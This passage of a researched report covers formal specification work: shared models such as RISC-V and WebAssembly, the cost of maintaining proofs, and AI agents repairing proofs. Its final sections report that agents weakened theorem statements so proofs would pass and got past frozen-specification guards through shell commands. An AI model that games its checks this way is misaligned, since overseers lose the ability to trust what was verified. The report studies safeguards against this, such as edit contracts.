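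Specifications that resemble programs seem to spread further. Several early TLA+ users were more productive in PlusCal, a notation closer to C that a tool translates into TLA+. P spread after many engineers had struggled with TLA+, and the ShardStore engineers took over models written in Rust. But P also had a dedicated team at AWS supporting it, and no study has separated the effect of the language from that of support and training. Familiar notation can also limit what a specification can express. The first TLA+ users had rejected Alloy because it could not conveniently describe complicated data, and the ShardStore team knew it was giving up expressive power when it chose Rust. Knowing a language also does not make people good judges of specifications written in it, as the experiment with Python programmers showed.

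Being able to run the specification may be more important. The specifications of ShardStore, Cedar and the authorisation engine all compute an answer, so a tool could compare each one with a separate implementation. Each comparison exposed mistakes in the specification. Chakarov and colleagues rejected the existing Java verifiers partly because the verifiers' specification language was not flexible enough for this approach. The approach is awkward when several answers are acceptable, as in data compression.

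### Are there enough specification writers?

In a 2021 post on its storage blog, AWS wrote that specifications are often large and complex and need experts to write them. The ShardStore project took 21 months of expert time, including the test programs. At that rate, 100 similar components would take 175 years of expert time, and S3 alone consists of hundreds of microservices. Later projects could reuse tools and experience, so the real figure would be lower. Brooker and Desai write that universities rarely teach even basic formal reasoning, so new graduates find formal methods tools hard to adopt. They expect AI assistants to help developers write formal models, much as the assistants already help with tests.

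AI assistance with formal notation would relieve the shortage of people who can write it, but would not produce more people who know whether milliseconds matter in an access rule. In the TLA+ and ShardStore projects, the engineers who knew the system learned enough formal specification to do useful work, and AI assistance should make this easier. Even the team of specialists working on the authorisation engine, who had the old code, misjudged some details and had to correct them against the old engine.

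All of these accounts come from people who worked on the projects or sell the tools. Chakarov and colleagues call their own paper a success story, and a company that gave up on a specification would have little reason to publish the fact. For example, the 2015 article on TLA+ reported that engineers at every level could learn the language in weeks. The difficulties of later users appeared in print only ten years afterwards, in an article about what AWS had done to overcome them. The published cases show that engineers without formal training can write and maintain useful specifications, but not how often such attempts fail.

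## Can shared specifications spread the human effort?

A company that has too few specification writers can use specifications that other people wrote. Suppose that a specification costs F to write, review and test, and that each project spends a further m on adapting it. If n projects use it, then:

```text
cost per project = F/n + m
```

*It's the Specification, Stupid!*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, gives a rough idea of F. It estimates the effort for 8 to 10 specifications of basic software at 100 to 120 person-years, or about 10 to 15 person-years each. The table uses 12 person-years (144 person-months) for F. The value of half a month for m is invented.

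| Projects | Cost per project, in person-months | The same if F doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144.5 | 288.5 |
| 10 | 14.9 | 29.3 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

Doubling F might allow a second team to review the whole specification. With 1,000 projects, this adds only about three working days to each project's share of the effort, so people can check a widely used specification far more thoroughly than any one project could alone. But the effort per project never falls below m, and sharing doesn't always save time. If a project could write the part it needs in four months, sharing would save it time only if at least 42 projects shared the specification.

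### What can people share?

| Kind | Example | What each project still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Generic property | The program never crashes | Choose which functions and inputs it covers |
| Model of a standard | RISC-V, an encryption algorithm, a message format | Check that the model matches the version and options in use |
| Library of definitions | Mathlib | State its own requirements using the definitions |
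| Requirement pattern | Every request eventually gets a reply | Choose the right pattern and fill in the events |

Generic properties need the least writing. One no-crash property and one machine model served all 123 libraries in the study by Anthropic and Theorem.

Standards are good candidates for shared specifications because every product that follows a standard must behave the same way. SHA-256, a standard method of computing a short fingerprint of a file, must give the same result on a phone as on a server. One formal definition can therefore serve both implementations, even if their code differs.

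Libraries of definitions make new specifications shorter. The sorting specification takes three lines of Lean because Lean's libraries already define `List.Pairwise` and `List.Perm`. By June 2026 Mathlib had over 270,000 theorems, according to Lean. Dafny and Verus have smaller libraries, with definitions and proved facts about collections such as sequences and maps.

*CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Lean library that would do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. The group includes researchers at Amazon, Google DeepMind and several universities. They want the library to cover the algorithms and data structures that a typical computer science graduate knows, so that developers can build systems from components that already have proofs. The library is at an early stage. *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (2026) describes its first shared definitions,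 including rules for how programs run step by step.

One of CSLib's examples is a version of merge sort, a fast sorting method, that counts its own comparisons. The specification has the two usual clauses, that the output is in order and that it is a rearrangement of the input. A theorem also limits the number of comparisons for a list of n items to n times log₂ n, with the logarithm rounded up. This limit covers running time, one of the things ordinary functional specifications leave out. But the programmer has to mark by hand each step that counts. If they forget to mark the comparisons, the count stays at zero, and the theorem holds for any sorting method, however slow. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that users could get these marks wrong.

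### Patterns for common requirements

In 1999 Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, tested the idea that most requirements about the order of events take one of a few forms. They had already proposed a set of patterns, each with templates in several formal languages. They then collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, covering systems such as communication protocols, avionics and databases. Of these, 511 (92%) fitted a pattern:

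| Pattern | Meaning | Specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Whenever P happens, S follows | 245 |
| Universality | P is always true | 119 |
| Absence | P never happens | 85 |
| Existence | P happens at some point | 26 |
| Precedence | P happens only after S has happened | 26 |
| Three other patterns | Longer sequences, or a limit on how often P happens | 10 |
| No pattern | | 44 |

Dwyer and colleagues, their collaborators and their students had written 304 of the 555 specifications. This probably didn't inflate the result, since this group also wrote more of the specifications that fitted no pattern than outsiders did. The survey shows that the patterns are common, but it did not test whether they help people write correct specifications. Dwyer and colleagues say that would require experiments on people.

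Templates should at least prevent some notation errors. One requirement in the paper is that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors. In temporal logic, this takes a deeply nested formula that few people could write correctly from scratch. About 10 of the collected specifications were clearly wrong.

A person still has to choose the right pattern. Suppose a company wants a manager to approve every refund, and an engineer chooses the precedence pattern, "a refund happens only after an approval". A single approval would then permit any number of later refunds. Dwyer and colleagues warn that the pattern does not match each event with its own predecessor, but an engineer who reads only the pattern's name could easily miss this.

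### The RISC-V model

An instruction set defines the operations that a processor can carry out and what each one does. RISC-V International's *Formal Specification of the RISC-V ISA* models the RISC-V instruction set in Sail, a language designed for this purpose. Prashanth Mundkur of SRI International wrote the original version, and others, especially researchers at Cambridge, developed it further. RISC-V International, the organisation responsible for the standard, has adopted the model, and a working group that includes Armstrong (2024) maintains it. In simplified notation, the model defines the instruction for adding a constant like this:

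```text
ADDI(constant, source, destination):
    register[destination] = register[source] + sign_extend(constant)
```

The function `sign_extend` widens the constant to the size of a register without changing its value.

Tools generate definitions for Isabelle, Rocq and Lean from the same text, as well as an emulator, a program that imitates the processor. Engineers can therefore run the model that others use in proofs. The emulator runs the standard RISC-V test programs and can start Linux, FreeBSD and seL4. Engineers also run random instructions on the emulator and an older simulator called Spike, and compare the results.

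Tests on real hardware have been less informative. Researchers ran about 7,000 small concurrent programs on a RISC-V processor. The standard allows a processor to reorder some memory operations, but this one behaved as if it never did, so the tests could not show whether the model describes the permitted reorderings correctly.

The comparison with Spike still exposes errors. In *Sail-RISC-V and Spike for RISC-V Vector*, Schlägl, Ruep and Große (2026) tested the vector instructions, which process many numbers at once. The Sail model and Spike disagreed on 0.23% of 85,338 test cases that contained only valid instructions, and on 3.73% of 76,955 cases that included invalid ones. In most of the disagreements in the second group, the model carried out an instruction that Spike rejected.

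Some disagreements were harmless, such as small differences from adding fractions in a different order. But Schlägl and colleagues confirmed that the model failed to set a flag when a subtraction would have gone below zero. If a program reports an error when this flag is set, someone could prove from the model that the program never reports the error, although on a correct processor it would.

The model can also fall behind the standard. RISC-V International requires the model to support a new part of the standard before freezing that part, but it waived this requirement for a debugging feature, according to its *Add Support into the Sail Golden Model* (2023).

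### WebAssembly and P4

WebAssembly, or Wasm, is a compact instruction format that web browsers can run. Its standard has included a complete formal definition from the start. For years, people wrote the formal rules and then a prose version, while others translated the rules for proof assistants. Rossberg (2025) explains in *SpecTec has been adopted* that the translators could not keep up.

In March 2025 the Wasm Community Group, which maintains the standard, voted to write future versions in the SpecTec language. Contributors now write each rule once. A tool turns the rules into the formal and prose text of the standard, an interpreter that can run Wasm programs, and definitions for Rocq. *Bringing the WebAssembly standard up to speed with SpecTec* (2024) reports that the interpreter passed every applicable test in the official suite. The work also exposed ten errors in five proposals that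 were ready for the next version. Rossberg says the developers found many bugs in the handwritten prose as well.

The tests checked only the rules for running programs, because SpecTec's interpreter relied on an older interpreter to decide whether a program is valid. In March 2025, the proofs that used the generated definitions covered only version 1.0 of Wasm. Rossberg (2025) announced version 3.0 as the current standard that September.

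Generating everything from one source prevents the prose and the formal rules from contradicting each other. But if the source contains a mistake, the prose, the interpreter and the Rocq definitions all contain it too, so comparing them won't reveal it. People need independently written tests or programs to find it.

P4, a language for programming network switches, started from a worse position, with 190 pages of informal prose and a 300,000-line compiler that sometimes did not match it. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) adapted SpecTec to P4 in *P4-SpecTec* and found 24 bugs across the prose and the compiler. Other researchers had formalised parts of P4, but the language's designers did not use those models, which stayed close to the 2021 version. The designers have now conditionally agreed to write future changes in the new formal notation, so the model should change with the language.

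### Can specifications from different projects fit together?

Shared specifications save the most effort when developers can combine them. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* (2026) describes a "Formal Babel", with dozens of incompatible definitions of C and of related matters such as how memory behaves. Proofs are usually compatible only if they come from the same group of tools.

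Two specifications can each be reasonable and still rest on incompatible assumptions. Consider this line of C, where `x` is an ordinary signed integer:

```c
if (x + 100 < x) return ERROR;
```

A C program might include a line to detect overflow, which happens when `x + 100` is too large to store as an integer. One formal definition of C might say that the result then wraps round to a negative number. Under that definition the line would detect every overflow, and a proof that the program is safe could rely on it. The C standard, however, leaves the result of an overflow undefined, so a compiler verified against a definition that follows the standard may assume that overflow never happens and delete the line. The safety proof and the compiler's proof are each valid under their own definition of C, but the compiled program no longer detects overflow.

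Galois wants each major programming language to have a single formal definition that covers everything real programs depend on, down to the hardware. Compilers would come with proofs based on these definitions, and verification tools would share foundations so developers could use a proof from one tool in another. Galois names CSLib as a step toward this. Barrett and colleagues plan to translate languages such as Rust and C++ into a common language called Boole, with specifications written in Lean. This would let programs in different languages share definitions, but people would have to trust the translation.

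The Communications of the ACM article calls for "big specifications" of instruction sets, operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries, databases and compilers. According to the article, a 2024 meeting at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge confirmed that developers have too few specifications they can combine into real applications. The article also describes writing specifications as largely a social process, because people with different interests have to agree on each one. AI systems can speed up the drafting and the proofs, but makers of competing databases would still have to agree on how a database should behave. The estimate of 100 to 120 person-years has no breakdown, so it is hard to tell how much time it allows for reaching agreement.

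### What if the shared specification is wrong?

An error in a shared model can undermine many guarantees at once. If 1,000 projects each write their own model, and each model has a 10% chance of containing a serious error, about 100 projects will have one. If they all use a single model with a 1% chance of a serious error, the expected number falls to 10. But that average comes from a 1% chance that all 1,000 projects are affected, and an attacker who found the error might be able to use it against every one of them. The buffer overflow that kirancodes found in Lean's runtime posed this kind of shared risk to compiled Lean programs.

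The usual reply is that shared models get more scrutiny. Arm, whose designs went into about 16 billion processors a year by 2017, is the best example. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project to generate executable specifications from the same source as the company's official manuals. One specification ran to 43,000 lines, and Arm (2017) reports testing its specifications with 11,000 programs that executed two billion instructions.

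Checking a specification against tests and processors can expose mistakes on either side, which Reid calls "a two-way street". Several teams at Arm used the specifications, for example to develop tests and design new processor features, according to Arm (2018). *Creating Formal Specifications of Real World Artifacts* (Reid, 2017) describes this as a "virtuous cycle", in which each group of users finds errors that would have affected the others.

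This reply is convincing for the parts of a model that many people use. Newer and less used parts get less attention, which may be why the RISC-V model still mishandled so many invalid vector instructions. Thorough testing also requires something to compare the model with, such as a processor or an older simulator. Nobody can run a library definition against hardware, but people can check that familiar facts follow from it. If Lean's definition of a permutation were wrong, somebody would probably have noticed when they could not prove that reversing a list gives a permutation of it. An odd convention is harder to notice. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, which causes no contradiction, so each project that uses the definition has to know this, and learning such conventions is part of m.

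Sharing helps least with rules that belong to one organisation, because only that organisation uses them. Every application that uses Cedar can rely on the same specification of how "permit" and "forbid" rules combine, but each application's developers still have to decide who may do what. Arm (2018) lists programming languages, network protocols, file systems and processors among the shared specifications that the field needs. A payroll program depends on most of these, but their specifications don't cover how much to pay an employee who changes jobs mid-month.

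## What happens to the specification when requirements change?

An employer may change its rule for paying someone who switches jobs mid-month, and the payroll program's specification then has to change too. Verified software can face three kinds of change:

- **The code changes but the specification doesn't.** Someone has to redo the proof, and an AI system can do this because the proof checker judges the result.
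- **The requirement changes.** A person has to decide what the new specification should require.
- **The world changes, and nobody touches the code or the specification.** The old proof still passes, but it may no longer guarantee anything useful.

### When only the code changes

Amazon's s2n library implements TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. Since November 2016, an automated system has rerun proofs about three parts of the library whenever developers submit a change. By 2018 it had run them 956 times, and people had needed to update the proofs by hand only three times, finishing each update before the code review ended.

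The proofs need little upkeep because a tool translates both the C code and the specification into logical formulas, and a solver checks that the two agree. Developers can usually rewrite a function's body without changing the proof. The record is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because some runs followed changes to unrelated code and some proofs cover only selected message lengths.

Proofs in Lean spell out more of the argument, so they break more easily. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, changed small Lean programs without changing their behaviour and then rechecked the old proofs. One change moves the body of a function into a helper:

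```lean
-- Before
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10

-- After
private def lastDigitHelper (n : Nat) : Nat := n % 10
def lastDigit (n : Nat) : Nat := lastDigitHelper n
```

The old proof replaces `lastDigit` with its definition and then simplifies the remainder. After the change, that definition is just a call to the helper, so the simplification fails. On average, 4.3% of the benchmark's handwritten proofs survived structural changes like this, compared with 13% to 27% of proofs by three specialised AI provers. But changing a single identifier repaired 109 of the 139 failures that Mandiga and Li tried to fix this way. They point out that their study measures how often proofs break, not how much work it takes to maintain them.

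AI agents can also make larger repairs. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026), agents fix bugs in a verified compiler and update its correctness proofs to match. As with lean-zip, a person can leave such repairs to the agents, provided the specification stays the same.

### What later changes to seL4 cost

Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report what it cost to change the seL4 kernel and redo its proofs by hand:

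| Change | Effort to build it | Effort to redo the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New call that combines existing calls | 1 day | about a week at most |
| Redesigned scheduler | not reported | 9 person-months |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Reply capabilities | not reported | about 1 person-year |

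Reply capabilities are single-use permissions to answer a message. Adding them affected less than 5% of the code but broke invariants about when the kernel could safely create and delete permissions. The team had to find new invariants and prove them for the whole kernel. The effort a change requires therefore depends more on how many invariants it affects than on how many lines of code. Gerwin Klein (2015) called predicting this effort "a bit of a black art" on the project's mailing list, and said that some experimental features had waited a long time because they were not yet suitable for verification.

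Optimisations mostly left the specification alone. According to NICTA's *3 Years After L4 Verified*, the big changes in its size came from new features. A new requirement can also make an old specification inadequate without adding a feature. The seL4 team wanted to prove that one part of a system cannot learn another part's secrets, but the specification left some choices open. Suppose a specification allows `visible` to be either 0 or 1. This code satisfies it and leaks the secret:

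```c
if (secret) visible = 0; else visible = 1;
```

The team had to replace such open choices with definite ones. This took 18.5 person-months, including repairs to the existing proofs, whereas writing the original specification had taken about four. Klein and colleagues do not report how much of the time went to deciding what the specification should require and how much to proofs, and only the proof work is easy to hand to an AI system. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to write seL4 proofs, partly to reduce the cost of maintaining them.

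The total effort also depends on how often requirements change, and there is little data on this. The standard for HMAC, a method of authenticating messages that s2n implements, changed once between 2002 and 2018, and the change did not affect HMAC's behaviour. That is weak evidence about business software, whose rules can change whenever a company changes a price or policy.

### An assumption that went out of date

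*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes in detail an AI-assisted repair after a requirement changed. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that reclaims memory another program no longer needs. It groups objects by age and can clear out the young ones without scanning all the old ones. At first it handled only objects that never change after creation, so an old object could not point to a younger one, which did not exist when the old one was created.

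The new version had to allow programs to change objects, so old objects could now point to young ones. The collector keeps a list of these pointers so that it doesn't delete a young object that an old one still needs. The proof needed a new invariant:

```text
Old:  no older object points to a younger one
New:  every pointer from an older object to a younger one is on the list
```

OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed the new invariant, and Wang decided it was the right one. Codex then did most of the proof repair over 12 days. It was active for about 59 hours and needed 415 human prompts, or about 40 on each day it worked. People had already spent more than a year laying the groundwork, and Wang did not measure how long the repair would have taken without AI.

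The proof checker accepted the main theorem on 29 April 2026. Two days later, an audit found that the specification of the C code still had the old condition as a precondition. Nothing had failed, because the old condition is stronger than the new one. If there are no such pointers, all of them are trivially on the list. But the guarantee did not apply to programs that used the new feature, which was the purpose of the project.

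A garbage collector's environment is the programs that use it. The people who changed CertiGC knew those programs were about to change, so they looked for outdated assumptions. If a change comes from outside the project, as when a bank starts accepting customers from another country, the specification's maintainers may not hear about it.

The audit started from the theorem's assumptions and checked whether the C specification justified each one. Other projects could do the same at regular intervals and have the running software report any input that violates a precondition. These reports would not cover assumptions that nobody has written down or that the software cannot check.

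### Reviewing a change instead of the whole specification

Suppose a bank approves single payments of up to £1,000 and decides to raise the limit to £5,000 for customers whose identity it has verified. In Lean, the old and new limits might be:

```lean
def OldLimit (approve : Customer → Nat → Bool) : Prop :=
  ∀ (c : Customer) (amount : Nat),
    approve c amount → amount ≤ 1000

def NewLimit (approve : Customer → Nat → Bool) : Prop :=
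  ∀ (c : Customer) (amount : Nat),
    approve c amount →
      amount ≤ 1000 ∨ (c.verified ∧ amount ≤ 5000)
```

A tool can first ask whether the new specification implies the old one. If it did, every program that satisfied the new limit would also satisfy the old one, and the change would allow nothing new. Here it doesn't, because a program may now approve £3,000 for a verified customer. To find everything that is newly allowed, the tool combines the new condition with the negation of the old one:

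```text
(amount ≤ 1000 or (verified and amount ≤ 5000))  and  amount > 1000
  =  verified and 1000 < amount ≤ 5000
```

With amounts in whole pounds, the change only adds permission for the program to approve payments of £1,001 to £5,000 for verified customers. If the drafter had left out `amount ≤ 5000`, the list of newly allowed behaviours would include payments of a million pounds, and a reviewer would probably notice.

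The tool can also check the implication in the other direction. The old specification does imply the new one, so nothing that was allowed has become forbidden. The bank's existing program therefore satisfies the new specification unchanged, even though verified customers still can't pay £3,000. The new specification permits the larger payments but doesn't require the program to approve them, so the bank needs another clause that specifies which payments the program must approve.

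A person can review this comparison even if the full specification runs to thousands of lines, because the comparison's length depends on the size of the change, not the size of the system. The bank's fraud team could also check it without knowing Lean, because it is about customers and amounts. The maintainers of AWS's authorisation engine faced a similar problem, which Chakarov and colleagues describe as ensuring that each change does only what is intended and does not alter behaviour for existing users. AWS's tool for comparing Cedar policies solves part of this problem.

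The comparison has to cover definitions as well as the text of the rule. Suppose `verified` used to mean that the bank had checked a passport, and someone redefines it to mean that the customer has confirmed an email address. Many more people can now make large payments, but an ordinary comparison would show no change because the text of `NewLimit` is the same. A tool that expands the old and new definitions would show the difference.

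A comparison can't reveal a mistake that both versions share, so people still have to review the first version in full. No tool can always determine whether one complicated specification implies another, but a tool may still find examples that the two treat differently. The experiments with capture-the-flag rules and Python assertions tested people on whole specifications rather than on changes. TiCoder's success with yes-or-no questions about concrete cases gives some reason to expect that people would do better with a short list of differences than with a whole specification.

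Some requirements need no new review when others change. Raising a payment limit would not affect the rule that transfers conserve money. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, adding scheduled payments did not affect that rule either, although the program grew from 106 to 265 lines.

### Who may edit the specification?

If the bank's program approves £3,000 and its proof fails, an agent can make the proof pass by correcting the program or by raising the limit in the specification. If the agent is allowed to edit both files, it may choose whichever edit is easier.

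Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026), in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, describe how many small edits can change what a project proves. They used ChatGPT to help with proofs about a controller for two connected water tanks. The controller had to meet four requirements: the tanks must never overflow, the water must settle at the target level in time, it must then stay there, and the system must behave acceptably for enough of the time. The project eventually passed Isabelle's checks with no unfinished proofs. An audit then found that 16 of the 100 original definitions and statements had materially changed. The main theorem had changed like this, in simplified form:

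```text
Intended:  if the settings are valid and the system runs as modelled,
           then all four requirements hold

Actual:    if the settings are valid and the last three requirements hold,
           then all four requirements hold
```

The theorem is true, but it assumes three of the four things it was supposed to prove. Another edit changed "below capacity" to "at or below capacity", so a full tank now counted as safe. Some of the 16 changes were improvements, such as defining terms that had been left open. The developers chose which versions to keep, so the model was not solely responsible.

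Woodcock and colleagues rebuilt the proofs with a tool called CAPRI, which gives each repair an *edit contract*. A typical contract might be:

```text
Task:       prove that water levels never become negative
May edit:   the proof of this theorem
Protected:  its statement, assumptions and definitions, and all other files
Forbidden:  unfinished proofs and new axioms
```

CAPRI accepts a repair only if Isabelle accepts the proof and the contract allows every edit. When the researchers deliberately replaced a theorem with a trivial one, Isabelle accepted it and CAPRI rejected it. If a proof requires a different definition or statement, a developer has to approve a wider contract that names the change, and the original task stays on record. CAPRI can't check whether an approved change is right, so the developer has to judge that.

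*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) applies a stricter rule to AI agents that write verified software for checking the answers of automatic solvers. After a person and separate AI agents have reviewed a specification, the system freezes it. The agents that write the code can't edit the specification, but they can report that it is unworkable and give evidence. Every result comes with a list of what people still have to trust, including any steps the proof skipped, with a reason for each.

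This rule was hard to enforce. In a test, two of three ways to edit a frozen specification worked, because the system blocked the agents' editing tools but not ordinary shell commands. Philipp closed those gaps, but the guards still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could write a small program to get around them. It would be safer to keep the official specification on a machine that the agents can't write to, as Lean's comparator procedure does with theorem statements.

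Under Wang's less formal rule, Codex could add lemmas freely but had to discuss any new or changed definition, and it could add a precondition only with evidence that the C program needed one. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* proposes read-only specification files and automatic checks for vacuous and weak specifications before a person reviews them.

Strict rules take up reviewers' time, because attempts at a proof often reveal real mistakes in a specification. The seL4 proof prompted about 300 changes to the abstract specification, and spending an hour reviewing each one would have taken a person about two months. Projects could reduce this time by submitting specification changes separately from code changes and listing the behaviours that each specification change newly allows or forbids. A reviewer could then approve a harmless rewording quickly and spend more time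 on a change to a payment limit.

The reviewer should also record the reason for each change, as MongoDB's developers did when they departed from the Raft protocol. Without that record, a later agent might mistake the bank's £5,000 limit for an error and change it back to £1,000, or apply it to customers who were never meant to have it.

Nobody yet knows how well such rules work over several years. The CertiGC repair took 12 days, Woodcock and colleagues studied one small system, and Philipp says the episodes he reports show what happened but don't show how often it happens. The s2n record is longer but predates AI agents. For a better test, researchers would follow a verified system that agents maintain through years of changing requirements. For each failed proof, the researchers would record whether the agents changed the code or the specification, who approved the change, and whether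 it later turned out to be a mistake.
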